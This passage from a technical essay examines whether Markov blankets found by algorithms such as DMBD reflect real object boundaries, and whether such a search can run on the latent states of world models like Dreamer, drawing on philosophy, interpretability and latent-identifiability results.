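If the motor command is the only internal variable, Pearl's rule puts the hammer in the patient's blanket, because the hammer and the command are both parents of the spinal neurons. The same rule gave the line of seven its thick blanket, but few people would accept a doctor's hammer as part of a patient's boundary. Making the spinal neurons internal doesn't help, because the blanket then includes the kick and anything else that can move the leg, such as a shove from another person. Friston's 2013 method would count that shove among the patient's active variables.

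One could reply that the model is too coarse. The hammer really stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spinal cord. Adding this signal to the graph moves the hammer out of the blanket, but nothing forces the modeller to stop there:

| Variables in the model | Blanket of the motor command |
|---|---|
| Hammer acts directly on the spinal neurons | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, hammer |
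| Add the signal from the stretched muscle | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, muscle signal |
| Add the chemical released at the last synapse | Patient's intention, spinal neurons, chemical |

Bruineberg and colleagues cite Michael Anderson, who saw no way to stop this retreat before it reached the chemicals at the nearest synapse. They conclude that detecting a blanket is not enough to determine a system's boundary.

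The example shows that a blanket depends on which variables the modeller lists, but it doesn't show that the modeller can also choose which of them form the blanket. Suppose the hammer and the brain are the only possible causes of firing. If the neurons fired, and the hammer struck but produced no muscle signal, then the brain must have sent the command. So once the muscle signal is on the list, knowing about the hammer is no longer enough to make the command independent of everything else.

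### Can anything connect the model to the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues consider three positions that a defender of blankets could take. A literalist holds that the world is a network of interacting parts, with blankets nested inside blankets. They think this could be interesting philosophy, but it would be an assumption that needs its own argument because it doesn't follow from the mathematics. A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries, and so needs a reason to trust one model over its rivals. Once that reason is available, it is unclear what the blanket adds. An instrumentalist treats blankets as useful parts of a model, which avoids this problem but gives up the more exciting claims about minds and organisms.

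Some realists add that only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy count. This doesn't exclude many systems, since researchers have described both the Earth's climate and the Watt governor (a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine) as minimising free energy.

Friston's collaborators had made realist claims before. Bruineberg and colleagues quote a 2019 paper in which Ramstead and others call their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological" because the blankets result from the systems' own dynamics. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, gives a further reason. In physics, something must be separable from its surroundings to count as a thing, and Ramstead takes this to mean that it has some conditional independence from them. A blanket in a good model would then represent a separation that exists whether or not anyone models it.

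This is a reason to think that things have blankets. Finding objects by searching for blankets requires the converse, that sets of variables with blankets are things, and the argument doesn't show that. Ramstead also defends free-energy models as the best models of a system given what we currently know about it. That is a reasonable standard for a model, but it makes the boundary depend on what the observer knows, much as the critics say.

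The journal published the critique with dozens of commentaries. One commentator rejected the contrast between map and territory, arguing that we only ever have models and that all knowledge is conditional. On this view, Pearl and Friston blankets differ, if at all, only in whether one applies them to hidden variables or to observations. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agreed that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a blanket that serves only as a tool, but preferred a continuum between the instrumental and ontological readings to a sharp division.

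Nobody can compare a model with the world except through another model, but some models are better than others. A boundary that appears in many good models of a system is more likely to belong to the system than one that appears under a single setting. One can also measure how much a boundary moves when the modelling choices change, which gives some practical meaning to the idea of a continuum between found and made blankets.

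Beck and Ramstead are close to instrumentalism. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* they deny that labelled objects need "some kind of metaphysical significance", and ask only that good labels help with prediction, generalisation and data compression. Their example is the proton, which is made of many smaller particles. Someone who knows that a thing is a proton, along with its position, momentum and spin, can predict how it will interact with other things while ignoring what goes on inside it. Work on the free energy principle usually starts from the idea that things minimise surprise, but Beck and Ramstead apply the idea of surprise to the observer, who finds the world less surprising after labelling something correctly.

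Elsewhere in the paper, Beck and Ramstead credit the free energy principle with treating boundaries as "not fictive" but as marking distinct objects. The two remarks are consistent if predictive success is evidence of a real separation. It may well be, but the critics were asking for this sort of further premise, and Beck and Ramstead don't defend it.

### If everything has a blanket

Vicente Raja and colleagues objected in 2021 that the free energy principle covers less than its supporters claim. As Ramstead restates their argument, anything the principle describes must have a Markov blanket, some interesting systems have none, and so the principle doesn't describe those systems. The candle flame is one of the disputed cases.

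Ramstead accepts the logic but denies that such systems lack blankets, citing Sakthivadivel's theorem about large systems. That theorem establishes only weak blankets, which are not enough to support this reply.

DMBD provides a better answer, at least for flames. Beck and Ramstead argue that many of these objections assume that blankets stay in place, and that their simulations settle the matter by modeling objects with moving boundaries. The fuse experiment supports them on moving boundaries, but showing that a suitable model exists doesn't answer Bruineberg and colleagues, who asked whether a boundary in the model belongs to the system.

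A property that every element has can't pick out objects, so a wide scope is also a drawback. Beck and Ramstead state that the intersection of any two blankets is also a blanket, which makes blankets sound even more plentiful than they are. In a one-way chain of seven links, the blanket of link 2 is {1, 3} and the blanket of link 5 is {4, 6}, which share no members. But their union, {1, 3, 4, 6}, is a blanket for links 2 and 5 together, so blankets are still plentiful. Defenders of the free energy principle want blankets to be common, but anyone using them to find objects needs them to be rare or needs another way to choose between them.

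The words "internal" and "external" also don't necessarily refer to physical location. Ramstead suggests reading them as "tracking" and "tracked". A person's organs are inside the body, but their state counts as external in a model of how the brain tracks them. Which states count as internal therefore depends on whose inferences the model describes.

### An agent at a fork in the road

Abram Demski, who works on AI safety, raised a different problem on LessWrong and credited it to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a graph's variables describe what is present at each place and time, and an agent at a fork goes left if a light is green and right if it is red. No fixed set of variables can enclose exactly the agent, because a set that covers both paths also encloses the path the agent didn't take, and a set that covers only the left path misses the agent whenever it goes right.

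Watching which way the agent goes doesn't help find its blanket, because a blanket is a property of the whole probability distribution, not of a single outcome. A model could have variables that follow the agent, such as the temperature of its skin wherever the skin is. But Demski argued that building such a model requires already knowing what the agent is, which makes the blanket unnecessary for finding it.

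One commenter replied that a blanket can be any quantity that makes two groups of variables independent, even a complicated function of many physical variables, and doesn't have to be a set of nodes in the original graph. Demski then conceded that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. Demski also noted that someone could know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

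The arrows in a causal graph distinguish inputs from outputs. If a blanket is defined by an arbitrary function of the variables, it has no such arrows, so it may no longer be clear what counts as sensing and what counts as acting. Another commenter suggested building a high-level causal model on top of the physical one and requiring that interventions on one correspond to interventions on the other.

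DMBD's changing labels are one way to get variables that follow an agent. If the elements are places along the two paths, the algorithm can label places on the left as internal in one run and places on the right as internal in another, without anyone locating the agent first. The same macroscopic variable z describes the agent in both runs. This answers the objection that a blanket must be a fixed set of places.

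They also create a new difficulty, since an agent's location can depend on both its inside and its surroundings. Suppose a bird moves east if it tries to fly east, if the wind blows east, or both, and that the effort and the wind each have an independent 50% chance of occurring. If the bird moved east without wind, it must have been trying. If it moved east with wind, the chance that it was trying is still 50%. The bird's effort and the wind were independent, but they become dependent once the bird's location is known.

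The general form of DMBD, in which only the blanket variables influence the labels, solves this problem if those variables capture both the wind at the bird's body and the force of its wings. The simpler version that Beck and Ramstead tested treats every turn as random. It could follow the agent past the fork but wouldn't connect the turn to the light or the agent's decision.

Demski's suspicion that the blanket isn't what locates the agent is also still partly right, because DMBD uses simplicity to choose among the many moving blankets.

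### What does the user settle in advance?

The philosophical critique is more useful as a set of questions about a particular algorithm. In DMBD, fitting the model to data can correct some of the user's choices but not others.

The choice of variables is the hardest to correct. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out, brain scans that record the combined activity of a patch of tissue cannot support a model of individual neurons firing. Such data can't show a boundary between two neurons in the same patch. Comparing ELBOs won't reveal a poor choice of variables either, because the ELBO measures how well a model accounts for one set of measurements, and the scores of models fitted to different sets aren't comparable.

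The zeros in the matrix A impose a blanket on every fitted model, whatever the data. If the inside and outside affect each other directly in the system, the fitted model can only account for the effect through b or noise.

The data have more influence over the number of objects, because the user sets only a maximum. But if that maximum is too low, the model can misrepresent the system. For example, a model that allows only one object has to merge two objects or treat one of them as part of the environment. Beck and Ramstead also allow an object to have no internal elements, and call the internal variables "possibly fictive", because other objects respond only to the blanket.

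The choice of blankets depends mostly on the preference for simplicity, and what counts as simple depends on the available models. Motion that follows one short nonlinear rule may need many dimensions in a linear model, so linear and nonlinear versions of DMBD could identify different objects.

How simple a model should be also depends on its purpose. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a burglar alarm whose owner relies on two neighbours to phone if it goes off. A model could include the neighbours' phone batteries, but this would add complexity without much improving its estimate of whether there has been a burglary. Someone studying missed calls would include the batteries and get a different blanket around each call.

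Simplicity may not always single out one partition. DMBD repeatedly found two partitions of Newton's cradle, and Beck and Ramstead don't report how much the partitions' ELBOs differed.

### When requirements fill the gap

C-DMBD is an extreme case because it explicitly adds the user's preferences to the score. Possati designed it for product designers, who want a surface that works as required, even if another fits the data better. Each requirement has a target and a tolerance. For example, an espresso cup should have an outer surface at 40–55 °C and a wall 2–4 mm thick, while the ranges for a travel mug are 22–38 °C and 6–10 mm. The algorithm subtracts a penalty from the ELBO for each requirement the blanket misses and increases the weight of that penalty while the requirement remains unmet.

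The most revealing test used 30 points with nearly uniform data. All five runs gave a blanket of 6 points for the espresso cup and 3 for the travel mug. Before Possati added any requirements, the best partition scored almost exactly the same as the next best. Earlier in the paper, Possati reports blankets of 10 and 8 points for what seems to be the same demonstration, and doesn't explain the difference.

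The scoring rule explains how uniform data can produce such consistent answers. The code compares each point's average with the average for each label, and it also subtracts a penalty from the blanket label's score when adding the point would move the blanket's average further from the requirements. When all the points look alike, comparing averages hardly separates them, so the penalty determines the label. The runs probably agreed because they used the same requirements. Possati similarly writes that the requirements "constitute" the type of object when the data are this uninformative.

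Possati's experiment shows that outside preferences can determine the labels when the data don't, and that the output looks just as definite when they do. It doesn't show that DMBD itself fails. The original algorithm has no requirements, and it models how measurements change over time, which the averages in Possati's code discard. On uniform data, its penalty for complexity should favour leaving most of the model unused, though Possati doesn't report how the original would label these points.

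Possati also measures the gap between the best and second-best partitions without any requirements, to show how strongly the data favour one answer. Users of DMBD could report a similar gap, such as the difference in ELBO between the best solution and the best one with substantially different labels. A small difference would mean that a minor change in the priors or settings might move the boundary.

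Possati separates Pearl's mathematical definition of a blanket from Friston's reading of it as a physical surface and from Beck and Ramstead's algorithm, and notes that the technical derivations don't depend on Friston's reading. That reading is only the reason for calling the result a surface, as Bruineberg and colleagues would expect.

### Three meanings of "artifact"

Someone who calls a blanket an artifact of the model could mean any of three things, and each calls for a different test.

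| Meaning | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary depends on the description | The hammer leaves the blanket when the model includes the muscle signal | Describe the same system with other variables and compare the boundaries |
| The boundary is not unique | Newton's cradle has two common partitions | Compare the scores of clearly different solutions |
| The data contain no boundary | The cup with nearly uniform data still gets a blanket | Run the same analysis on data known to have no boundary |

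The result is simply false only when the data contain no boundary. The critique by Bruineberg and colleagues gives no general reason to expect the data to lack one. Their argument is compatible with strong, repeatable patterns of independence in the data, as long as no one treats these patterns as a physical boundary without further argument.

A boundary that isn't unique can still be real. Newton's cradle contains both a moving ball and two groups of balls that exchange momentum, so either partition describes something that happens. But having more than one boundary is a problem for a rule that refers to "the" boundary of an object. If an AI system had to avoid crossing a person's boundary, and two equally good solutions placed it differently, the system would need some other reason to choose between them.

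Real properties often depend on how a system is described. A car's speed, for example, depends on the frame of reference. Position and velocity are an obvious choice for describing particles, and a boundary in those terms is easy to interpret. A trained network's latent variables have no such obvious description, because one can often rotate their coordinates and compensate elsewhere in the network without changing its predictions.

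## Does a blanket survive a change of latent coordinates?

Changing the coordinates of a latent state may change its Markov blankets even if every prediction stays the same. A physicist could likewise describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, but nobody would mistake that distance for an object. It is harder to tell which description of a latent state is the natural one.

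Suppose the encoder produces a latent state w, the transition function f gives the next latent state, and the decoder g turns w into an image. Take any invertible map φ and use φ(w) as the latent state instead. The rest of the model then needs three adjustments:

- The new encoder runs the old one and then applies φ.
- The new transition applies φ⁻¹, then f, then φ.
- The new decoder applies φ⁻¹ and then g.

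Each φ⁻¹ cancels the φ before it, so the new model predicts the same images as the original, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish the two. Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) prove the converse in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*. If two models give the same distribution over observations, and neither decoder turns two different latent states into the same image, then a smooth invertible map connects their latent states.

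The blanket survives some of these changes. Whether s and z are independent given b depends only on the information each of them carries, so the internal variables can be re-encoded among themselves, and so can the external ones. Adding b to s also preserves the independence, because b is given and can be subtracted again. But φ can break the blanket if it mixes internal variables with external ones, or moves part of either into the blanket.

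### One chain in five descriptions

Take the symmetric chain s ↔ b ↔ z again, with equal and independent noise in each variable. Its coupling matrix, which has 2 for each variable's decay and −1 for each coupled pair, is also its inverse covariance matrix, so the zero for s and z makes b a state blanket. Now replace s and z by their scaled sum, p = (s + z)/√2, and their scaled difference, m = (s − z)/√2. The equations of motion become:

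- dp/dt = −2p + √2 b + noise
- db/dt = √2 p − 2b + noise
- dm/dt = −2m + noise

The factor of √2 keeps the noise equal and independent. The difference m is decoupled from both b and the sum p, while p is coupled to b. So b still passes the test for a state blanket, but it now separates p from m, each of which mixes the old inside with the old outside. b is also now a path blanket, which it wasn't in the original chain.

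A further change of coordinates removes the remaining coupling. The variables u = (p + b)/√2 and v = (p − b)/√2 evolve independently of each other and of m. The eigenvectors of the coupling matrix are u, v and m, which decay at rates of about 0.59, 3.41 and 2 respectively. Because the three variables are independent, every way of labelling them external, blanket and internal passes both the state test and the path test.

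Other rotations move the blanket to a different variable or destroy it:

| Coordinates | Coupled pairs | Variables that are state blankets |
|---|---|---|
| s, b and z | s–b and b–z | b |
| b, with the sum and difference of s and z | sum–b | b or the sum |
| s, with b and z rotated by 45° | s with each of the other two | s |
| s, with b and z rotated by 30° | All three pairs | None |
| Eigenvectors | None | Any of the three |

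All five rows describe the same system, and a world model could generate the same images from any of them. If s and z were two balls joined by a spring b, only the first row would have a variable for each ball.

### What DMBD's observations pin down

DMBD is well protected against this when its data are measurements of particles. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead require each element's measurements to depend on just one of the macroscopic variables s, b and z. Suppose three particles give noisy readings of s, b and z respectively. In the sum-and-difference description, the first particle's reading depends on (p + m)/√2, and so on two macroscopic variables. The zeros in the emission matrices rule this out, so DMBD can't use the rotated description.

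This removes most of the freedom, leaving mainly the choice of coordinates within each of s, b and z. Beck and Ramstead limit that choice further by making the noise in the macroscopic variables independent and fixing its average size. Neither the choice of coordinates nor the constraints on the noise affect which particles are inside.

The defence fails when the "observed elements" are latent coordinates, because the map φ then acts on the elements themselves before DMBD receives them. If someone records p, b and m as the three elements, each can have its own label and macroscopic variable, and every zero in the model holds. The constraint therefore no longer rules out the rotated description. Someone who recorded s, b and z from an equivalent network could get labels that fit equally well but disagree about what is inside the blanket.

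One could run DMBD on the decoder's predicted images and treat patches of each image as the elements. That would tie the labels to places in the scene. But DMBD would then be searching video, and it could find objects without showing how the latent state represents them.

### What training leaves open

Even a perfectly faithful latent model could have any of the five sets of coordinates in the table. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines when a latent model is faithful to its environment. Different physical states must have different latent states, and predicting the next latent state must give the same result as encoding the actual next state. Applying φ throughout the model preserves both properties. Training might still favour natural coordinates in practice, even though the predictions don't require them.

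Real models fall short of this standard. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three kinds of world model on simple control tasks, including CartPole, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. They ran each model forward without new observations and compared its predicted latent states with those it encoded from the actual outcome. A score of 100% means perfect agreement. These are the CartPole scores after ten steps:

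| Model | Trained on the true physical state | Trained on images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95% | 64% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97% | 30% |
| LeWM | 100% | 97% |

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards despite poor latent predictions, perhaps because other parts of the agent compensated. LeWM learned without rewards and predicted well over ten steps, but failed the task when trained on images. A couplings matrix computed from an inaccurate transition function may contain links that don't exist in the environment, whatever the coordinates.

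Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested the effect of coordinates directly by passing CartPole's physical state through up to three layers of invertible mixing before giving it to LeWM. The mixing lost no information, but LeWM solved the task only with one layer or none. Training is therefore sensitive to the coordinates of its input, though this doesn't mean that LeWM finds one latent variable for each physical quantity.

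A successful probe doesn't show this either. A probe is a small network trained to recover a known quantity, such as the pole's angle, from the latent state. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scrambled the exact physical state with an invertible nonlinear map, a nonlinear probe still recovered it perfectly, although a linear one did badly. A probe could likewise recover both s and z from the eigenvectors u, v and m, even though neither has its own coordinate.

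### When sparse dynamics single out the coordinates

Lachapelle and colleagues ask when a preference for few links is enough to recover the true variables. In their main example, a camera films a tree, a robot and a ball. The tree can stop the robot or deflect the ball, and the robot can push the ball, but nothing moves the tree. An operator controls only the robot. The learner has to recover the three positions from the images and the operator's commands.

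They prove that the learned links match the true ones, apart from the order of the variables, under the following assumptions:

- The image determines every latent variable, apart from independent noise.
- Latent variables affect one another only from one time step to the next.
- The learner knows how many latent variables there are and fits the data distribution exactly.
- The learned model has no more links than the true one.
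- The effect of the past on the present varies enough from one state to another, a condition they call sufficient influence.

The learned variables may still be partly mixed, but the learned version of variable A can include some of variable B only if B has at least the same incoming and outgoing links as A. Each variable usually also has a link to its own future.

If s, b and z had nonlinear dynamics that met these conditions, the blanket would survive, because mixing some of b into s or z doesn't break the partition. Everything linked to s is also linked to b, so the learned s could include some of b. It couldn't include any of z, because s affects its own future but not z's. The learned b would contain only b. The same rule applies to Friston's full partition with one variable of each kind. The learned external variable could include some of the sensory one, and the learned internal variable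 some of the active one, but no other mixing could occur.

The theorem can't apply to the linear chain, though. Using the chain's eigenvectors as coordinates gives the same predictions with no links between different variables, so the description with the fewest links is the wrong one. The chain fails the condition of sufficient influence, which requires the past's effect on the present to vary with the state. In a linear system with constant noise, that effect is the same in every state. DMBD's macroscopic variables also follow a linear rule with constant noise, so a preference for sparse links couldn't identify them without the observed elements.

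Two-way interaction causes another problem. Lachapelle and colleagues consider a robot that follows the ball while also pushing it. The robot and the ball then have identical links, and the learned variables can mix the two positions in any way. For the same reason, an agent that both senses and acts on an object could be hard to separate from that object.

Actions can help recover the original variables. If a command affects only the robot, then under similar conditions one learned variable will depend on the robot's position alone, though the others might still mix all three positions. If every variable has its own command, the learner can recover all of them without being told which command affects which variable. In the chain, a push on z alone changes the coordinates along all three eigenvectors, so a preference for actions with few effects would favour the original z.

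These have to be actions in the environment. A researcher can also change one latent number and rerun the model, but "change this number and hold the others fixed" is a different intervention in each set of coordinates. Passive video isn't enough by itself either. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* that predicting observed transitions does not determine what would happen under different actions, unless one adds interventions or further assumptions.

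The assumptions are hard for a world model like Dreamer to meet. When a ball rolls behind a wall, the image no longer determines its position, which violates the first assumption. Dreamer's training also doesn't limit the number of links, so it doesn't favor the sparsest description. Lachapelle and colleagues tested their learning method on synthetic data, where they knew the true variables and could check the result.

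### Choosing coordinates for sparsity

Other methods take a trained network and look for coordinates in which its parts interact sparsely. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes an early attempt, which chooses new directions in each layer using the Jacobian between neighbouring layers, drops directions that don't affect the output, and tries to minimise the remaining interactions. The method found interpretable features in small networks trained on modular arithmetic and image classification. On two small language models, TinyStories-1M and GPT-2 small, the interactions stayed fairly dense, and the features were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, a standard method that chooses directions by how much the data vary along them.

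*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains new features to interact sparsely. A sparse autoencoder expresses a vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The method trains one on the input and another on the output of a transformer's MLP (a small network inside each layer). Each keeps only its k strongest features at a time. Training encourages both accurate reconstruction and a sparse Jacobian between the two sets of features, so that each input feature affects few output features.

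Much of the Jacobian's sparsity exists even without training for sparse interactions, because only k features are active on each side and so at most k² entries can be non-zero. If k were 32 and each dictionary had 10,000 features, at most 1,024 of the 100 million entries could be non-zero, or about 0.001%. A blanket search that treated each of these zeros as a missing physical coupling would find blankets almost everywhere. The active features also change with the input, so two features that don't interact now may interact a moment later.

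Even an exact, invertible change of coordinates can create blankets. In a system with symmetric couplings and equal noise where every variable affects every other, no variable screens off any other. But a rotation can always turn this system into a line, or a set of shorter lines, in which each variable affects only its neighbours. Each variable that isn't at the end of a line is then a state blanket between the two sides. Software for calculating eigenvalues often performs this rotation as its first step.

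State blankets are especially easy to create by changing coordinates. For any Gaussian steady state, some linear map makes all the variables independent at each moment, so every partition then passes the state-blanket test. Making whole trajectories independent is harder. For example, no linear change of coordinates can split the one-way chain s → b → z into parts that evolve separately. This is another reason to test for path blankets, although a change of coordinates can create those too, as in the symmetric chain.

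If a researcher chooses coordinates that minimise interactions and then searches for blankets, the result partly reflects how the coordinates were chosen. Lachapelle and colleagues can safely prefer sparse links because, under their conditions, no equivalent model has fewer links than the true one. A researcher who can't establish those conditions risks finding a blanket when the data contain no boundary. A blanket is better evidence if something other than a preference for few interactions determined the coordinates, such as known actions or the design of the network.

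### Using the network's own neurons

Neurons are one such choice, and not an arbitrary one, because a network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). In scaled sum and difference coordinates, the original vector is (0, √2), which the function leaves unchanged, so converting back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons therefore changes what the network computes, unless the nonlinear function changes too.

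Several studies in 2026 suggest that the neurons in a transformer's MLPs are a better basis for understanding the network than most interpretability researchers had thought. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing how a language model reaches an answer. Researchers had doubted neurons for years because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions.

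In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata advises treating them only as a rough guide.

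Neurons also look simpler when we consider what they contribute as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its contribution is easy to describe, but the two facts have little in common besides the name. If a world model reused a neuron like this for two objects, no single division of neurons into an inside and an outside would fit both objects.

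The number of neurons that affect each prediction also matters, because a search has to consider all of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its "expert" subnetworks for each token. The model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same loss limit to 23 open models and found that, in the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed grew about twentyfold. A larger model is therefore not necessarily easier to search, even if it needs a smaller share of its neurons.

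A transformer's MLP neurons are also distinct from the residual stream, the running vector that they add their outputs to and that later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression by superposition in the residual stream even if the neurons have none. An analysis of the neurons could then find different boundaries from an analysis of the stream, because the stream's coordinates might mix features that separate neurons wrote.

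These results on neurons all come from language models. They make neurons a reasonable first choice of coordinates for a blanket search in a world model, since nobody selected the neurons to make interactions disappear. But the results don't establish that each neuron in a world model belongs to one object, or that neurons for different objects interact only through a blanket. For example, a neuron for "moving left" could have one clear meaning and still respond to every ball in the scene.

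## Can the search be run on a recurrent world model?

DMBD accepts any set of numbers that change over time, so one could run it on a recurrent world model's recorded latent state. But the labels would be hard to interpret, even if the network's neurons were good coordinates. The latent state of a model like Dreamer summarises what the model can infer about its surroundings, and the model's time steps are long enough to make indirect influences look direct.

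### How Dreamer's latent state changes

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced the recurrent state-space model as part of an agent called PlaNet, and Dreamer still uses it. The memory hₜ is a deterministic function f of hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the last action. The model samples the random part zₜ from the encoder's posterior when it has a real image, and from the transition function's prior when it imagines the future. An image can influence the next memory, hₜ₊₁, only through zₜ. PlaNet needed both parts to plan well. A purely random state tends to lose information over several steps, and a purely deterministic one can't represent more than one possible future.

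In Dreamer, f is a gated recurrent unit. It updates each number in the memory to (1 − g) × old value + g × candidate, where the gate g lies between 0 and 1. The random part, z, is a set of categorical variables, each of which takes one of several values. According to Hafner and colleagues, the memory has 1,024 numbers in the smallest version of Dreamer and 12,288 in the largest. In the version that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested, z adds 512 numbers, from 32 categorical variables with 16 options each.

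Newer variants change how the model learns from images but keep these dynamics. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares three of them. One reconstructs the image, one predicts the next image's encoding, and one matches the latent state to the current image's encoding.

### What DMBD would receive

The latent state doesn't come divided into elements, so the user has to choose them. In the smallest Dreamer, the obvious choices are:

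| Elements | Number | Measurements per element | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single numbers in h | 1,024 | 1 | Each can mean something different |
| Categorical variables in z | 32 | 16 | They leave out the memory |
| Blocks of the recurrent network | 8 | 128 | One block could hold several objects |

*pyDMBD* requires every element to have the same number of measurements. Treating all 1,536 numbers in h and z as separate elements would meet this requirement, but a single categorical variable might then be partly inside the boundary and partly outside.

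DMBD's shared emission matrices also assume that elements are alike, as particles are. Suppose one number in h rises as a ball moves right and another falls. They carry the same information, but DMBD needs separate roles to describe them. A thousand unlike numbers could need hundreds of roles. With only a few roles, DMBD would mostly group numbers that rise and fall together. The software can give each element its own switching probabilities, but separate emission matrices for each element don't appear in its documentation.

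Actions are easier to include. In the software, the macroscopic variables follow x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise, where B determines the effects of a control signal u(t), which can be the agent's action. Without the control term, an action that turns the camera would look like random noise affecting every object at once.

But the agent's policy chooses actions using h and z, which causes two problems. If an action depends on variables both inside and outside the boundary, holding the action fixed makes those variables dependent on each other, just as knowing the pavement is wet makes rain and the sprinkler dependent. Any influence the surroundings have on the object through the agent's choice also disappears from A, because it appears as an effect of the control signal instead. Choosing actions at random avoids both problems. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's test data would be suitable, since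 they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with smoothly varying random actions.

### Estimates of the world can have different boundaries

The PlaNet paper compares the recurrent state-space model to a nonlinear Kalman filter, a method that keeps a running estimate of a hidden state and corrects it with each measurement. Kim likewise describes Dreamer's latent state as a belief state, one that represents a probability distribution over the environment's hidden state.

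Observing something changes a belief about it but needn't change the thing itself. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use this difference to distinguish models of physical processes from models of beliefs. A ball keeps rolling when a wall hides it from the camera, but Dreamer's latent state changes abruptly if the ball reappears earlier than predicted. Both kinds of model can make the same predictions, so accurate predictions don't show which kind a network has learned.

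Suppose two parcels sit on one scale, and a model receives only the scale's reading of their total weight. Each parcel's weight differs from its expected value by an independent amount with variance 1, and the scale's error also has variance 1. The reading then has variance 3, and its covariance with each parcel's weight is 1. The best estimate of each parcel's deviation from its expected weight is therefore one third of the reading's deviation. If the reading is 3 units higher than expected, the model should estimate that each parcel is 1 unit heavier than expected and that the scale reads 1 unit too high.

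The two parcels' weights are independent, but the model's estimates of them are always equal, so the estimates are perfectly correlated. The model needs to store only one number for both, and a search for blankets among the estimates would treat the two separate parcels as one thing.

The estimates of the two weights have a covariance of +1/3, but the model's remaining uncertainty has the opposite correlation. Given the total, the covariance of the weights is 0 − (1 × 1)/3 = −1/3, because if one parcel is heavier than estimated, the other is probably lighter than estimated. The two covariances add up to zero because the weights are independent.

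The latent state can also have boundaries that the world lacks. If the images contain no information about a variable, its estimate stays constant and is therefore independent of everything else. The direction of influence can also reverse. In the one-way chain s → b → z, z has no effect on s, but the two are correlated at steady state, so a model that observes only z should revise its estimates of both. If the first reading of z has noise variance 1 and is 1 unit higher than expected, the estimate of s rises by about 0.09.

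These problems shrink when each object has its own clear measurements. If each parcel had its own scale, the two estimates would be independent. Video comes closer to this when both objects are fully visible than when they overlap or one hides the other.

### Frames that are too far apart

The zeros in DMBD's matrix A are realistic only if the time steps are short, and the one-way chain shows how short. If nothing else changes, raising s by 1 has these effects after a time t:

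- s is higher by e^(−t)
- b is higher by t e^(−t)
- z is higher by (t²/2) e^(−t)

The last of these is zero only when t is zero. A model trained on frames separated by t would have to learn these effects as its one-step rule:

| Time between frames | Effect of s on next b | Effect of s on next z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The apparent direct effect of s on z is half as large as the real effect of s on b when frames are one time unit apart, and twice as large when they are four units apart. A transition function can therefore be perfectly accurate and still lack the zeros that DMBD assumes.

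The noise also changes, because over one time unit part of the noise that enters s reaches b and z. The accumulated noise in s then has a correlation of about 0.32 with the noise in b and 0.09 with the noise in z, but DMBD treats the noise as independent by default.

World models often use widely spaced frames. Hafner and colleagues' agent repeats each action for four frames in Atari games and two in visual control tasks, though it acts on every frame in Minecraft. PlaNet repeated each action to shorten the planning problem and kept only the last image from each set of repeats. Collisions may be too fast for any realistic frame rate. In Newton's cradle, momentum crosses the row almost instantly, so the balls at the two ends would seem to push each other directly.

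Influence can also travel several links within one step of a network. *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention* (2025) treats the attention between parts of a latent state as a causal graph. With several attention layers, it has to count paths across all of them, because one layer can pass information from s to b and the next can pass it on to z.

### Gates, discrete values and shared noise

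Any number in Dreamer's memory can affect any other within one step, even though the recurrent weights form eight blocks with no connections between them. At each step the network also receives a linear mixture of the action, z and the whole of h, which the designers included so that the blocks could exchange information.

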